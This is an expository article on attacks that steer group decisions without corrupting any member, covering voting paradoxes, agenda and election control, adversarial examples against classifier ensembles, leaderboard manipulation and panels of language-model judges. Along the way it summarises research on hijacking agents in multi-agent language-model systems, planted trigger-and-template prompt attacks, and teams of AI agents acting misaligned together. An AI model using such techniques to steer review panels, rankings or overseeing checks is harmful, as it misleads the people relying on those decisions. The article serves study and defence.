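# Attacks on a group decision that leave every member intact

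## What an attack on a group decision is

A group decision combines the outputs of several members into one result. A jury returns a verdict, a bank's credit committee approves a loan, three image classifiers vote on whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and a network of computers agrees on which of two payments came first. People use groups for these decisions largely because the result can still be right when one juror or classifier makes a mistake. Organisations now increasingly use fixed panels of language models, the systems behind chatbots, to check facts, review code and grade the output of other models, as Li and Hai (2026) point out in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

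Someone who wants a group to decide wrongly can bribe, replace or break into its members, or can leave them alone and only choose what the group has to decide on. A lobbyist who drafts the questions for a committee can do the latter, and so can the sender of a file that several virus scanners will examine. This second kind of attack has no settled name, and research on it is spread across voting theory, machine learning, distributed computing and AI safety. Here, "group attack" means an input that makes a group decide wrongly although the attacker controls no member.

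### Members, rule and attacker

Call the input $x$. Member $i$ receives $x_i$, which may be all of $x$, a part of it, or a version presented in some particular way, and returns an output $v_i$. An aggregation rule $A$ turns the outputs into the decision:

$$d = A(v_1, \dots, v_n)$$

Majority vote and averaging are both aggregation rules. So is a language model that reads every member's answer and writes a summary, though it is much less predictable. The attacker chooses $x$ and sometimes how to present it to the members, meaning which questions to ask, in what order, and how to divide $x$ into pieces. The attacker cannot modify a member, dictate its output or replace the rule.

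"Wrong" usually means wrong by an outside standard, such as whether the defendant committed the crime. When members vote on their preferences and no fact settles the matter, a different standard is needed. For instance, the outcome could count as wrong if most members prefer an available alternative.

On any given input a member can be hijacked, fooled or sound.

The attacker chooses the outputs of a hijacked member. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies a system in which a manager program splits a task into subtasks, gives each subtask to a group of ten language-model agents with the same role, and combines their answers. The attacker controls two agents in one group and writes their answers, refining them over up to 15 rounds against an imitation of the whole system. When the attacker knew the other agents' answers, the aggregation rule and the manager's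 model, success rates reached 100% against existing rules. An attacker who knew none of these still got a wrong final answer on 61% of news tasks when the manager summarised the ten answers.

A fooled member is outside the attacker's control but gives a wrong output on the attacker's input. The standard case is an image classifier given an adversarial example, which is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to cause an error. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker changes each number slightly, and the size of the perturbation is usually measured as the largest change to any one number. *Solving adversarial examples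 requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. An ordinary network examined in the paper labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0% when changes up to that limit are allowed. One of the most robust networks in the comparison still labels 71.07% correctly under the same limit.

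*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear classifier to explain how a small perturbation can have a large effect. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every number moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, then with $n$ numbers and weights of average magnitude $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though no single number moves by more than $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so if the average magnitude were 0.1, a perturbation of 8/255 would move the total by almost 10. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave linearly enough for the method to work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's classification of a photograph with a perturbation about as big as the smallest step an 8-bit image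 can record.

A member is sound if it does what its specification requires on the attacker's input. For example, a virus scanner may be specified to flag any file that contains a signature from a given list. If it passes a harmful file with no listed signature, it is still sound. Because the test applies only to the attacker's input, a classifier advertised as 90% accurate is fooled if it mislabels the attacker's picture, even if its average accuracy remains 90%.

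Whether a member remains sound therefore depends largely on how demanding its specification is. If a juror's task is to reach the true verdict, the juror fails whenever the verdict is false, but if the task is only to judge honestly on the evidence heard in court, the juror can convict an innocent person and remain sound.

### What "without compromising any member" means

A group attack is strict when every member is sound. The claim that an attack works "without compromising any member" can mean this, or it can mean only that the attacker hijacked nobody, even if the attack fooled several members or all of them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the loose sense in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of systems built from several language-model agents. They describe attacks that intercept or rewrite messages between agents "without compromising endpoint models". The models at both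 ends keep their weights and instructions, but they receive forged messages, and a model that acts on a forgery may well be doing something its specification forbids.

Some attacks that seem to leave every member intact do not meet even the loose definition. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied an attacker who alters no model weights and leaves the user's own agent alone, but places a trigger phrase in the user's query and a hidden template in one remote agent. The attack fails the definition because that agent carries text the attacker planted. The phrase and the template each look harmless alone, and the harm appears when the system routes them to the same place.

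Most research on manipulated group decisions among AI agents assumes a bad member from the start, as Wang and colleagues do. Yang and colleagues sort the literature into eight recurring attack paths, three of which typically end in a corrupted group decision. Two of the three begin with an attacker who controls a participant or a shared component such as the message router. The third begins with an outsider or an ordinary user whose inputs each look acceptable but do damage in combination. Their review leaves out voting among models inside a single agent, which is closer to the ensembles of classifiers that machine-learning researchers attack with adversarial examples.

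This focus on bad members shapes the defences. Wang and colleagues propose an aggregation rule that picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough share of the other answers, and it cut the success of every attack they tested to nearly zero. Their proof that the rule is safe assumes that the agents outside the attacker's control give answers clustered around the correct one. An input that misleads most of the ten agents makes that assumption false even when no agent is malicious, and the rule would then tend to select whatever the misled agents agree on.

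### Why people trust groups

The classic mathematical case for deciding as a group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so that learning that one voter erred gives no information about the rest. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the group's size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

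If three independent voters are each right 90% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.243$. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, so its error rate is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single voter. With five such voters, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

The theorem depends most on two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the group faces one fixed question. Independence is hard to achieve. Voters who never speak to each other and vote in secret may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room, and any such common cause makes their errors coincide. Li and Hai note that language models, too, often err on the same cases. The assumption of one fixed question gets less attention because it hardly looks like an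 assumption. The theorem starts from a yes/no question that somebody has already chosen, and it offers no protection against the person who chose it.

The 90% is an average over the questions the voters ordinarily meet, but an attacker can pick a kind of question on which they do much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of court cases, where people who judge guilt correctly more often than not may still do worse than a coin toss when the witnesses seem honest but are lying. If each of three independent voters is right only 10% of the time on the kind of question the attacker picks, then by the same arithmetic the majority is right 2.8% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

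An attacker doesn't need such a hostile kind of question, either. Even if three classifiers were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong on about 28 of every 1,000 ordinary inputs. If the classifiers give the same answer each time, someone who finds one of those 28 inputs can submit it repeatedly. Condorcet's theorem limits how often a group fails on questions that turn up by chance, but security requires the stronger guarantee that nobody can find or build a question on which the group fails.

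### How a group can fail when its members do not

When a group with an odd number of members decides a yes/no question by majority vote, the decision can be wrong only when more than half of the votes are wrong, which takes two members out of three or five out of nine. So an attacker has to fool most of the group. To get a wrong decision from a group whose members are all sound, the attacker has to break an assumption behind this reasoning.

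Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has claimed more broadly that a group can behave badly even when every member behaves well. He is concerned with corrigible agents, which are honest and cooperative and help people notice and correct mistakes. In his example, a group working for a user first asks one of its members what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour would be best according to that description. Both questions are innocent and both answers may be honest, but together they make a procedure that pursues a written description of the user's values, including any errors in it, with no step that keeps the user able to object. Christiano also worried about patterns of behaviour that spread through a large group because they are good at spreading. He thought that problem could probably be solved, and regarded the problem of innocent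 steps combining badly as an important open question in theory.

His example has no attacker, and the group is doing something more elaborate than voting. It is relevant because the fault lies in how the questions fit together, so inspecting any single member would not reveal it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues raise a similar worry about teams of AI agents in a recent paper, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. They warn that agents trained one by one to act as people intend can still act in misaligned ways as a team.

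The argument about majority voting rests on more conditions than it seems to. The group answers one question, the rule counts votes and nothing else, and all members read the same input in the same way. Each of them sees the whole input and knows what it needs to know. Finally, most of them get the answer right. An attacker can go after any of these:

- Change the questions. A committee that reaches its decision through several votes can arrive at different results depending on which questions it votes on, and in what order, while its members' opinions stay the same.
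- Exploit a rule that reads more than votes. If the rule averages how confident the members are, shifting their confidence can reverse the decision without changing a single vote.
- Make members read one input differently. Two programs can open the same file, each follow a defensible reading of the file format, and find different contents. The effect resembles a Byzantine fault, in which a broken component sends conflicting values to different parts of a network, except that here no component is broken.
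- Divide the input. Each member examines a piece and correctly finds it harmless, and the harm lies in the combination. Christiano has proposed dividing inputs as a defence, under the name security amplification, on the hope that small pieces are too simple to carry an attack.
- Choose what each member learns. *Lying with Truths* (2026) defines a version of this in which every fragment of evidence is true and the collection makes a false hypothesis more believable than the real one. Whether the members stay sound depends on whether their task was to find the truth or to reason well from what they received.
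- Find an error that most members share. This is the route that remains when the question, the rule, the reading of the input and the evidence are all beyond the attacker's reach. It cannot be strict if the members' task is to answer the question correctly, because more than half of them must get it wrong. Adversarial examples make it a practical threat. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that models with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same altered input.

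## Choosing the questions and the order of votes

Whoever decides what a group votes on can often decide the outcome, even when every member votes sincerely and the aggregation rule counts every vote correctly. This power usually belongs to a chair or a secretary, but outsiders may share it. A company can choose whether to file one planning application or three, and the user of an AI review panel may write the checks that the panel applies.

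### Splitting one decision into several questions

The standard example comes from the law. A defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give three judges these views:

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
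| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, one finds only a valid contract, and one finds only a breach. If the court votes on the outcome, the defendant wins 2 to 1. If it votes on each issue and combines the results, the defendant loses, because a majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach. No judge has made a logical mistake. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the doctrinal paradox. It can arise in any group of three or more whose decision depends on two or more smaller ones.

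The judges at least disagree about the outcome. With three conditions in place of two, the group can overrule all of its members at once. Suppose a panel approves a program for release only if the program is secure, correct and properly licensed:

| | Secure? | Correct? | Licensed? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
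| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three members would reject the program, but it passes every check 2 to 1, so a panel that votes check by check approves it.

A group whose members all want to reject can still pass every check by majority vote, but only if there are at least three checks. Suppose the group has $n$ members, with $n$ odd. Each member votes "no" on at least one check, so there are at least $n$ "no" votes in total. A check can pass with at most $(n-1)/2$ "no" votes, so two checks can both pass only if they receive no more than $n-1$ in total, which is one too few. Three checks can all pass with up to $3(n-1)/2$ "no" votes, which is at least $n$ for any odd group of three or more.

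Requiring a larger majority on each check gives only limited protection. With ten members and a 90% threshold, each check can pass with one "no" vote, so if each member votes "no" on a different check, ten checks are enough to approve something that all ten members reject. In general, if a check needs a share $t$ of the votes to pass, about $1/(1-t)$ checks are enough. Only requiring a unanimous vote on every check prevents this entirely.

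Whether the attack is strict depends on the members' task. If the program has a security hole and no other fault, members 2 and 3 missed the hole, so they were fooled on that check even though they were right to reject the program. If the checks are matters of judgement, such as whether a price is reasonable, the attack is strict because no member has to be wrong. An attacker who cannot write the checklist might still aim for the same pattern by making sure that each weakness of a harmful submission is visible to only one member.

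### Why better counting does not solve the problem

One might hope that some cleverer way of counting would always give sensible answers to connected questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet four modest conditions when the questions include two separate statements and their combination, as in the contract case:

- The rule works for any mixture of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
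- All members count equally.
- The group's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.
- The group's answers are complete and consistent. It accepts either a statement or its negation, and everything it accepts can be true together.

The three judges are enough to show why. Exactly two of them support each of the statements "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both". Because the rule counts judges equally and treats all questions alike, it must accept all three statements or reject all three. The court contradicts itself either way. If the rule accepts them, the court holds that there was a contract and a breach but not both. If it rejects them, the court holds that there was neither a contract nor a breach, but that there were both. Larger odd groups can split in the same way. In an even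 group, one question that divides the members equally is enough to cause a problem, because the statement and its negation have the same support.

The theorem is about contradictions, so it doesn't cover a panel that votes only on the three checks, which never contradicts itself. The panel votes yes on all three and approves the program, even though every member wants to reject it, because nobody asked them to vote on the program itself. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) considers rules that must respect every consensus, including an implicit one like this. It shows that, for almost all sets of questions, such a rule must make one member a dictator if it also decides question by question.

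One way to avoid the contradictions is to limit how opinions can vary. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that they disappear if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the "yes" voters are on one side and all the "no" voters on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. The three reviewers cannot line up like this, because each is the only objector on some check and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Opinions in a real committee may line up well enough on ordinary business, but that gives little protection against someone who looks for the cases where they don't.

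### Voting on reasons or on outcomes

The obvious defence is to vote on the outcome. All three reviewers then vote to reject, and splitting the decision achieves nothing. But a small calculation shows a drawback of outcome voting. Suppose each of three members judges each of the three checks correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| Rule | Approves a program with no faults | Approves a program that fails one check |
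|---|---|---|
| Majority on each check, then combine | 91.8% | 2.6% |
| Majority on the whole program | 81.9% | 1.9% |
| Any objection by any member blocks | 38.7% | 0.05% |

On ordinary submissions, outcome voting rejects about twice as many good programs as check-by-check voting and approves slightly fewer bad ones. But when an attacker can produce the split pattern, check-by-check voting always approves the attacker's submission, while outcome voting never does.

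But outcome voting is open to the opposite attack. Someone can block a good program by making just two of the three members doubt it, even if they doubt different checks. Under check-by-check voting, the other two members would outvote each of those doubts. So a group should vote on outcomes if it fears wrongful approval more than wrongful rejection, and has some reason to vote on each check if it fears wrongful rejection more. Giving any member a veto over any check stops wrongful approvals best, but it also rejects most good programs in this example.

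Kornhauser and Sager proposed that courts choose between the two methods in each case by a "metavote", in which the judges discuss which method suits the case and then vote on which to use. They would consider factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and whether the issues are independent. This takes the choice away from whoever drafts the questions. It works better if the judges vote before they know which method favours which side, since otherwise it may become another vote on the outcome.

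### Choosing the order

A chair who cannot split the question may still choose the order in which options meet. Suppose three members rank three options as follows:

- Member 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Member 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Member 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

X beats Y by 2 to 1, Y beats Z by 2 to 1, and Z beats X by 2 to 1. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in the 18th century. Each member has a perfectly coherent ranking but the majority has none. If the group votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides everything:

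| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members vote sincerely | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | winner against Z | Z | Y |
| Y against Z | winner against X | X | Z |
| X against Z | winner against Y | Y | X |

When members vote sincerely, the chair can make the favoured option win by introducing it last. Members who look ahead may vote differently. In the first row, member 1 sees that X would lose to Z in the second vote, so votes for Y to avoid Z, their least favourite option. The chair then needs a different order, but every option still has an order that makes it win.

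It is debatable whether any result here is wrong. Two members always prefer something else to the winner, so no other choice would have satisfied a majority either. A fourth option removes the doubt:

- Member 1 ranks them B, A, D, C.
- Member 2 ranks them A, D, C, B.
- Member 3 ranks them C, B, A, D.

Everybody prefers A to D, but B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C, each by 2 to 1. If the group votes on A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D, it ends up with D. Every vote was sincere, yet all the members like D less than A, which they eliminated in the first round. This is a strict group attack by almost any standard.

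A chair who knows everyone's preferences can find such an order quickly, using a method from *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987). The chair starts with the favourite and finds the options it beats, then the options those beat, and so on. If this search reaches every option, the chair can make the favourite win by putting the options to the vote in the reverse of the order in which they were found, ending with the favourite. If the search misses any option, no order will work.

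The method fails whenever another option is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every rival one against one, because such an option wins under any order that includes it. Cycles are also fairly rare if opinions are random. With three members, three options and all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. But a chair who can add or remove options doesn't have to wait for a cycle to occur. *Propose or Vote* (2025) examines a procedure that takes this power away from the chair by letting each member either propose an option or vote on others' proposals. The paper describes equilibria (situations in which no member gains by acting differently) that select the Condorcet winner.

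### How far a sequence of votes can go

Cycles are normal when options vary continuously, as budgets and locations do. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair can then often lead a group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes.

A small example shows the mechanism. Three members want a clinic as near to their homes as possible. On a map marked in kilometres, they live at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The clinic is planned for (1, 1), a sensible place between them, and the chair proposes one move after another:

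| Vote | New site | Distance for member 1 | Distance for member 2 | Distance for member 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | |
| 1 | (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (−2.8, 2.9) | 4.03 | 7.39 | 3.01 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (6.7, 6.7) | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 2 and 3 |

For each proposal, the chair draws a straight line through the homes of two members and proposes moving the clinic across it, to a point just short of the current site's mirror image. The move would bring the clinic slightly closer to both members, so they vote for it, while the third member may end up several kilometres farther away. After four votes, the clinic is more than twice as far from every member as it was at the start. Three more such moves would take it beyond (10, 10).

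McKelvey's theorem applies to any group of three or more in which each member prefers options closer to their own ideal point, as long as the options vary in at least two dimensions and every option loses a majority vote to some other. It doesn't apply when the options vary in only one dimension, such as a single tax rate, because the rate that the middle member favours beats every other. With two or more dimensions, an option that no other can beat exists only if the members' ideal points balance around it in a special way, and a slight change of opinion usually destroys that balance.

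The theorem also assumes a powerful chair, who knows what everyone wants, can propose anything, can hold as many votes as necessary and decides when to stop. The members compare each proposal only with the current one. In the clinic example, all three members would choose the original site over the final one if they voted between the two. A rule that lets any member bring back an earlier option would therefore undo the damage in this case, though it could also let members keep returning to the same options.

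### Experiments with agendas

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe trying to steer a vote in a large flying club they belonged to. The club was about to decide the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. They designed the agenda around what they knew of the members' preferences, and the club chose the kind of fleet Plott and Levine wanted. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the agenda changed the outcome, since nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under a different one.

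In the laboratory, the experimenters paid participants different amounts depending on which option the group chose. Because they set the payments, they knew how each participant ranked the options and could change the agenda while keeping the rankings the same. Under an agenda in their model, the group divides the options into two sets, chooses one set, and repeats the process until one option is left. For example, a club might first decide between a large and a small fleet, and then decide which aircraft to buy.

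To predict the result, Plott and Levine had to specify how people vote between two sets of options. A member might choose the set with their favourite option, avoid the set with the worst one, or compare the average value of the options in each set. Members may use different rules, so the model predicts how a mixture of such voters would vote at each step. Changing the agenda changed what groups chose, mostly in the direction the model predicted.

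These experiments are good evidence that an agenda can influence how real people vote, but they don't show that it always will. Plott and Levine wrote that the limits of the effect were "not yet known". When members vote between two sets of options, they are partly guessing how later votes will go, so discussion could change their votes in ways it would not change a straight choice between two options.

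In a later experiment, *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob gave a designer control over which options went to which subcommittees, who chaired them and how they voted. The designer could steer the group's choice, yet participants thought the procedure was fair, so this kind of influence is hard to detect from complaints. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a committee voted on a known series of proposals. Chairs arranged the series in their own favour, and members punished them only weakly for it. But members also traded support for each other's proposals, which favoured the early ones. Because they were not voting on each proposal separately, a theory that assumes sincere votes would not fully explain what happened.

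### Adding, removing and dividing options or voters

A 1992 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues founded the study of what computer scientists call election control. In their model, a chair knows all the voters' rankings, expects them to vote sincerely, and wants a particular candidate to win. Unlike someone who bribes voters, the chair changes only who stands, who votes, or how the election is divided into stages.

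The simplest form is adding a spoiler. Suppose nine people each vote for one candidate. Five support Dana and four support Carl, so Dana wins. If the chair adds Eve, whose views are close to Dana's, and two of Dana's supporters prefer Eve, then Carl wins with four votes to Dana's three and Eve's two, even though nobody has changed their mind about Dana and Carl.

Bartholdi and colleagues compared plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most votes, with Condorcet voting, which elects the candidate who beats each of the others head to head. They call a rule immune if the chair can never control the result, and vulnerable if a computer can always quickly find a way to do so when one exists. A rule is resistant if control is sometimes possible but finding a way is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

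| Rule | Immune to | Resistant to | Vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | none of the six forms | every change to the candidates (adding, deleting, partitioning) | every change to the voters (adding, deleting, partitioning) |
| Condorcet voting | adding candidates | every change to the voters | deleting or partitioning candidates |

Partitioning candidates means holding a preliminary round among some of them, and partitioning voters means splitting the voters into two committees that each nominate a finalist. Adding and deleting voters fits the idea of a group attack only loosely, because every voter remains sincere but the group's membership changes.

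Under Condorcet voting, the chair cannot make a favourite win by adding candidates, because a new candidate cannot help one who already loses to somebody. Choosing which candidates to delete is easy, because the chair only has to remove everyone who beats the favourite. Under plurality voting, each spoiler takes votes from several candidates at once, and its effect depends on which others are standing, so the chair may have to try a great many combinations. Adding voters is easier to plan under plurality, where each one adds one vote to one candidate, than under Condorcet voting, where each one affects every pairwise contest.

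### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

A "resistant" rule guarantees much less than a security engineer would want. Resistance is based on NP-completeness, which describes how the work of controlling an election grows in the hardest cases as elections become very large. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that it doesn't show that a typical election is hard to control.

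Many group decisions are also small enough for an ordinary computer to try every combination of possible spoilers. With 20 of them, there are about a million combinations. An attacker who can influence many decisions can ignore the hard ones and attack those where a quick search succeeds. Good cryptography requires a random key to be hard to find, but a rule that is hard to control in its worst cases may still be easy to control in typical ones.

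The protection could be even weaker if the chair uses several methods at once. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) extends the theory to attackers who do this, for example by adding some candidates and deleting some voters.

A chair can change the outcome of a vote by bundling several issues together, as legislatures do with omnibus bills. Suppose three members all like two proposals and dislike a third, and each accepts a bundle if they like more than half of it. The third proposal fails 0 to 3 on its own but passes 3 to 0 when bundled with the other two. *Bundling attacks in judgment aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) proves that finding the best bundles is computationally difficult in the worst case, but it also finds a sharp threshold when opinions are random. If each member agrees with the chair on each issue with probability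 at least one half, there is almost always a way of bundling that gets the chair's view approved on every issue, and a computer can find it efficiently. If the probability is below one half, the chair cannot use bundling to force through even one issue.

### Controlling connected questions

Bundling is the reverse of the three-check attack, in which the chair gained by splitting. Other work, including *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016), studies control by adding or deleting questions. The Kemeny procedure avoids contradictions by choosing the consistent set of answers that disagrees least, in total, with the members' own answers.

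The procedure handles the three-check case well if the members also vote on whether to approve the program. Answering yes to everything disagrees with each member twice, on one check and on approval, for a total of six disagreements. Rejecting the program because of one failed check produces only four, so the procedure rejects it. If the chair deletes the approval question and leaves the three checks, answering yes to all three produces three disagreements and every other answer produces at least four, so the panel approves the program. Removing the approval question reverses the decision, even though that question looked redundant because its answer follows from the others.

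A chair can also choose which members answer which questions. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, in *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, call this control by bundling judges. In the three-check case, a chair who gives each check to a single member can avoid the member who would fail it.

Checking a list of questions in advance catches only some of these attacks. Majority answers cannot produce a contradiction between two statements, because two majorities always share at least one member, who would have to believe both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so a list is safe under majority voting only if every possible contradiction comes down to two answers. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) found in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that testing a list for this property, which they call safety of the agenda, is probably even harder in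 the worst case than solving an NP-complete problem. The test also covers only consistency, so a list of three independent checks passes it even though the group can still approve something every member would reject.

### Model leaderboards

Public rankings of AI models are a current example of control by adding candidates and choosing questions. On LMArena, now called Arena, people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ and assumes that A beats B with probability

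$$\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}$$

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method inherits weaknesses of the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets a point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. B wins by 3 points to 2. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of A. The first three voters rank the options B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. A now wins by 7 points to 6, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

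Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 recorded votes on 55 models to simulate two ways of raising a chosen model's rank. The first was to add up to ten copies of whichever existing model would help the chosen model most. This usually raised the chosen model by one to seven places, but one model rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th. The second was to add honest votes on carefully chosen prompts. Extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 prompts could change a ranking. Using both methods together raised one model 45 places. The researchers did not test either method on the live site, and they expect that larger leaderboards would need proportionally more manipulation.

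A company can also gain from copies of its own model for a different reason. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that all voters share the same underlying preferences, so endless voting would produce one correct ranking. With a limited number of votes, luck also affects the ranking, and each copy gives the company another chance to be lucky. If each copy independently has a 30% chance of being lucky enough to come first, the chance that at least one of two copies is that lucky is 51%. Luck can have a large effect when scores are close, as they were on Arena, where the top model then beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

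To defend against copied models, Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models and, where the votes disagree with that ranking, giving all the models concerned the lowest of their scores. They proved that copies then bring little benefit. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups of prompts equally, so that adding many Hungarian prompts has less effect. They also tested a defence against added copies, a version of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half for second, a third for third and so on. In the five-voter example, A would then need three copies to win instead of one. On the leaderboard data, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. There is also some evidence from real elections in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru, which has used the modified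 one. Researchers found that strategic nomination seemed much less effective in Nauru.

### Panels of language models

The voters on those leaderboards are people, and there is less evidence about groups whose members are language models. The closest test is in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studies panels of three models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. When the evidence conflicted and the panel had three possible verdicts, it declared the claim supported or refuted in 88.7% of cases on one set of claims. The rate fell to 18.7% when the panel had four verdicts, which gave it a better way to report the conflict. In 13 of the 27 remaining errors, one model had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. This isn't strictly a group attack, because there was no attacker and the models may have been wrong to take sides even with three options.

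Wording can have an even larger effect, but it works by changing the votes themselves. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. An attacker who used this effect would be exploiting a weakness of the members, since a model that reverses its answer because of the wording is hardly intact.

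An attack on the order of votes might also work on a single model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a model comparing answers in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rankings then depend on which model's answers serve as the baseline. This happens partly because judges are influenced by which answer they see first, and showing each pair in both orders helps. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that such cycles are common and get worse with weaker judges. A model may behave this way because it contains something like a committee. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several coherent rankings often predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does.

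If the judge in a knockout contest has preferences that form such a cycle, whoever sets the order of matches can pick the winner, just as a committee chair can by setting the order of votes. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a panel of models by holding their rankings fixed and changing only the order of the votes.

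## Rules that weigh confidence as well as votes

An image classifier gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and votes for the label with the highest score. An ensemble, a group of models that decide together, can use only the votes, but many ensembles also use the scores, because a model that gives its label 0.99 is usually more reliable than one that gives it 0.40. An attacker can then influence the ensemble's decision through the scores as well as the votes.

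### Averaging

The simplest such rule averages the members' scores and picks the label with the highest average. The winner can be a label that no member chose:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

C may be a sensible compromise here, as it is a close second for both models. The same arithmetic also lets an attacker overturn a majority. Suppose three scanners score a harmful file, and the attacker finds a harmless-looking change to the file that shifts their scores:

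| | Score for "harmful" before | Score for "harmful" after | Vote, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | harmful |
| Scanner 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | harmful |
| Scanner 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | harmless |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | |

The average now favours "harmless", although no scanner has changed its vote. Scanner 3 was already wrong before the attack, and the other two are still right. Those two are sound if their task is only to pick the right label, but perhaps not if their scores should also be accurate.

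Averaging does have one firm guarantee. Write $s_i(c)$ for the score that member $i$ gives to label $c$. If every member ranks A first, then $s_i(A) > s_i(c)$ for every member and every other label. Adding these inequalities over the $n$ members and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(A) > \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(c)$$

so A also has the highest average. The same proof works if some members have more weight than others. An attacker who leaves every vote alone therefore needs at least one member that already disagrees.

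A single member may be enough to change the group's decision. If there are two labels and every other member gives the correct one a score of 0.51, a member that gives it 0 can outweigh as many as 49 of them. Some ensembles instead add up logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to the scale from 0 to 1. Logits have no upper limit, so one very confident member can outweigh any number of others.

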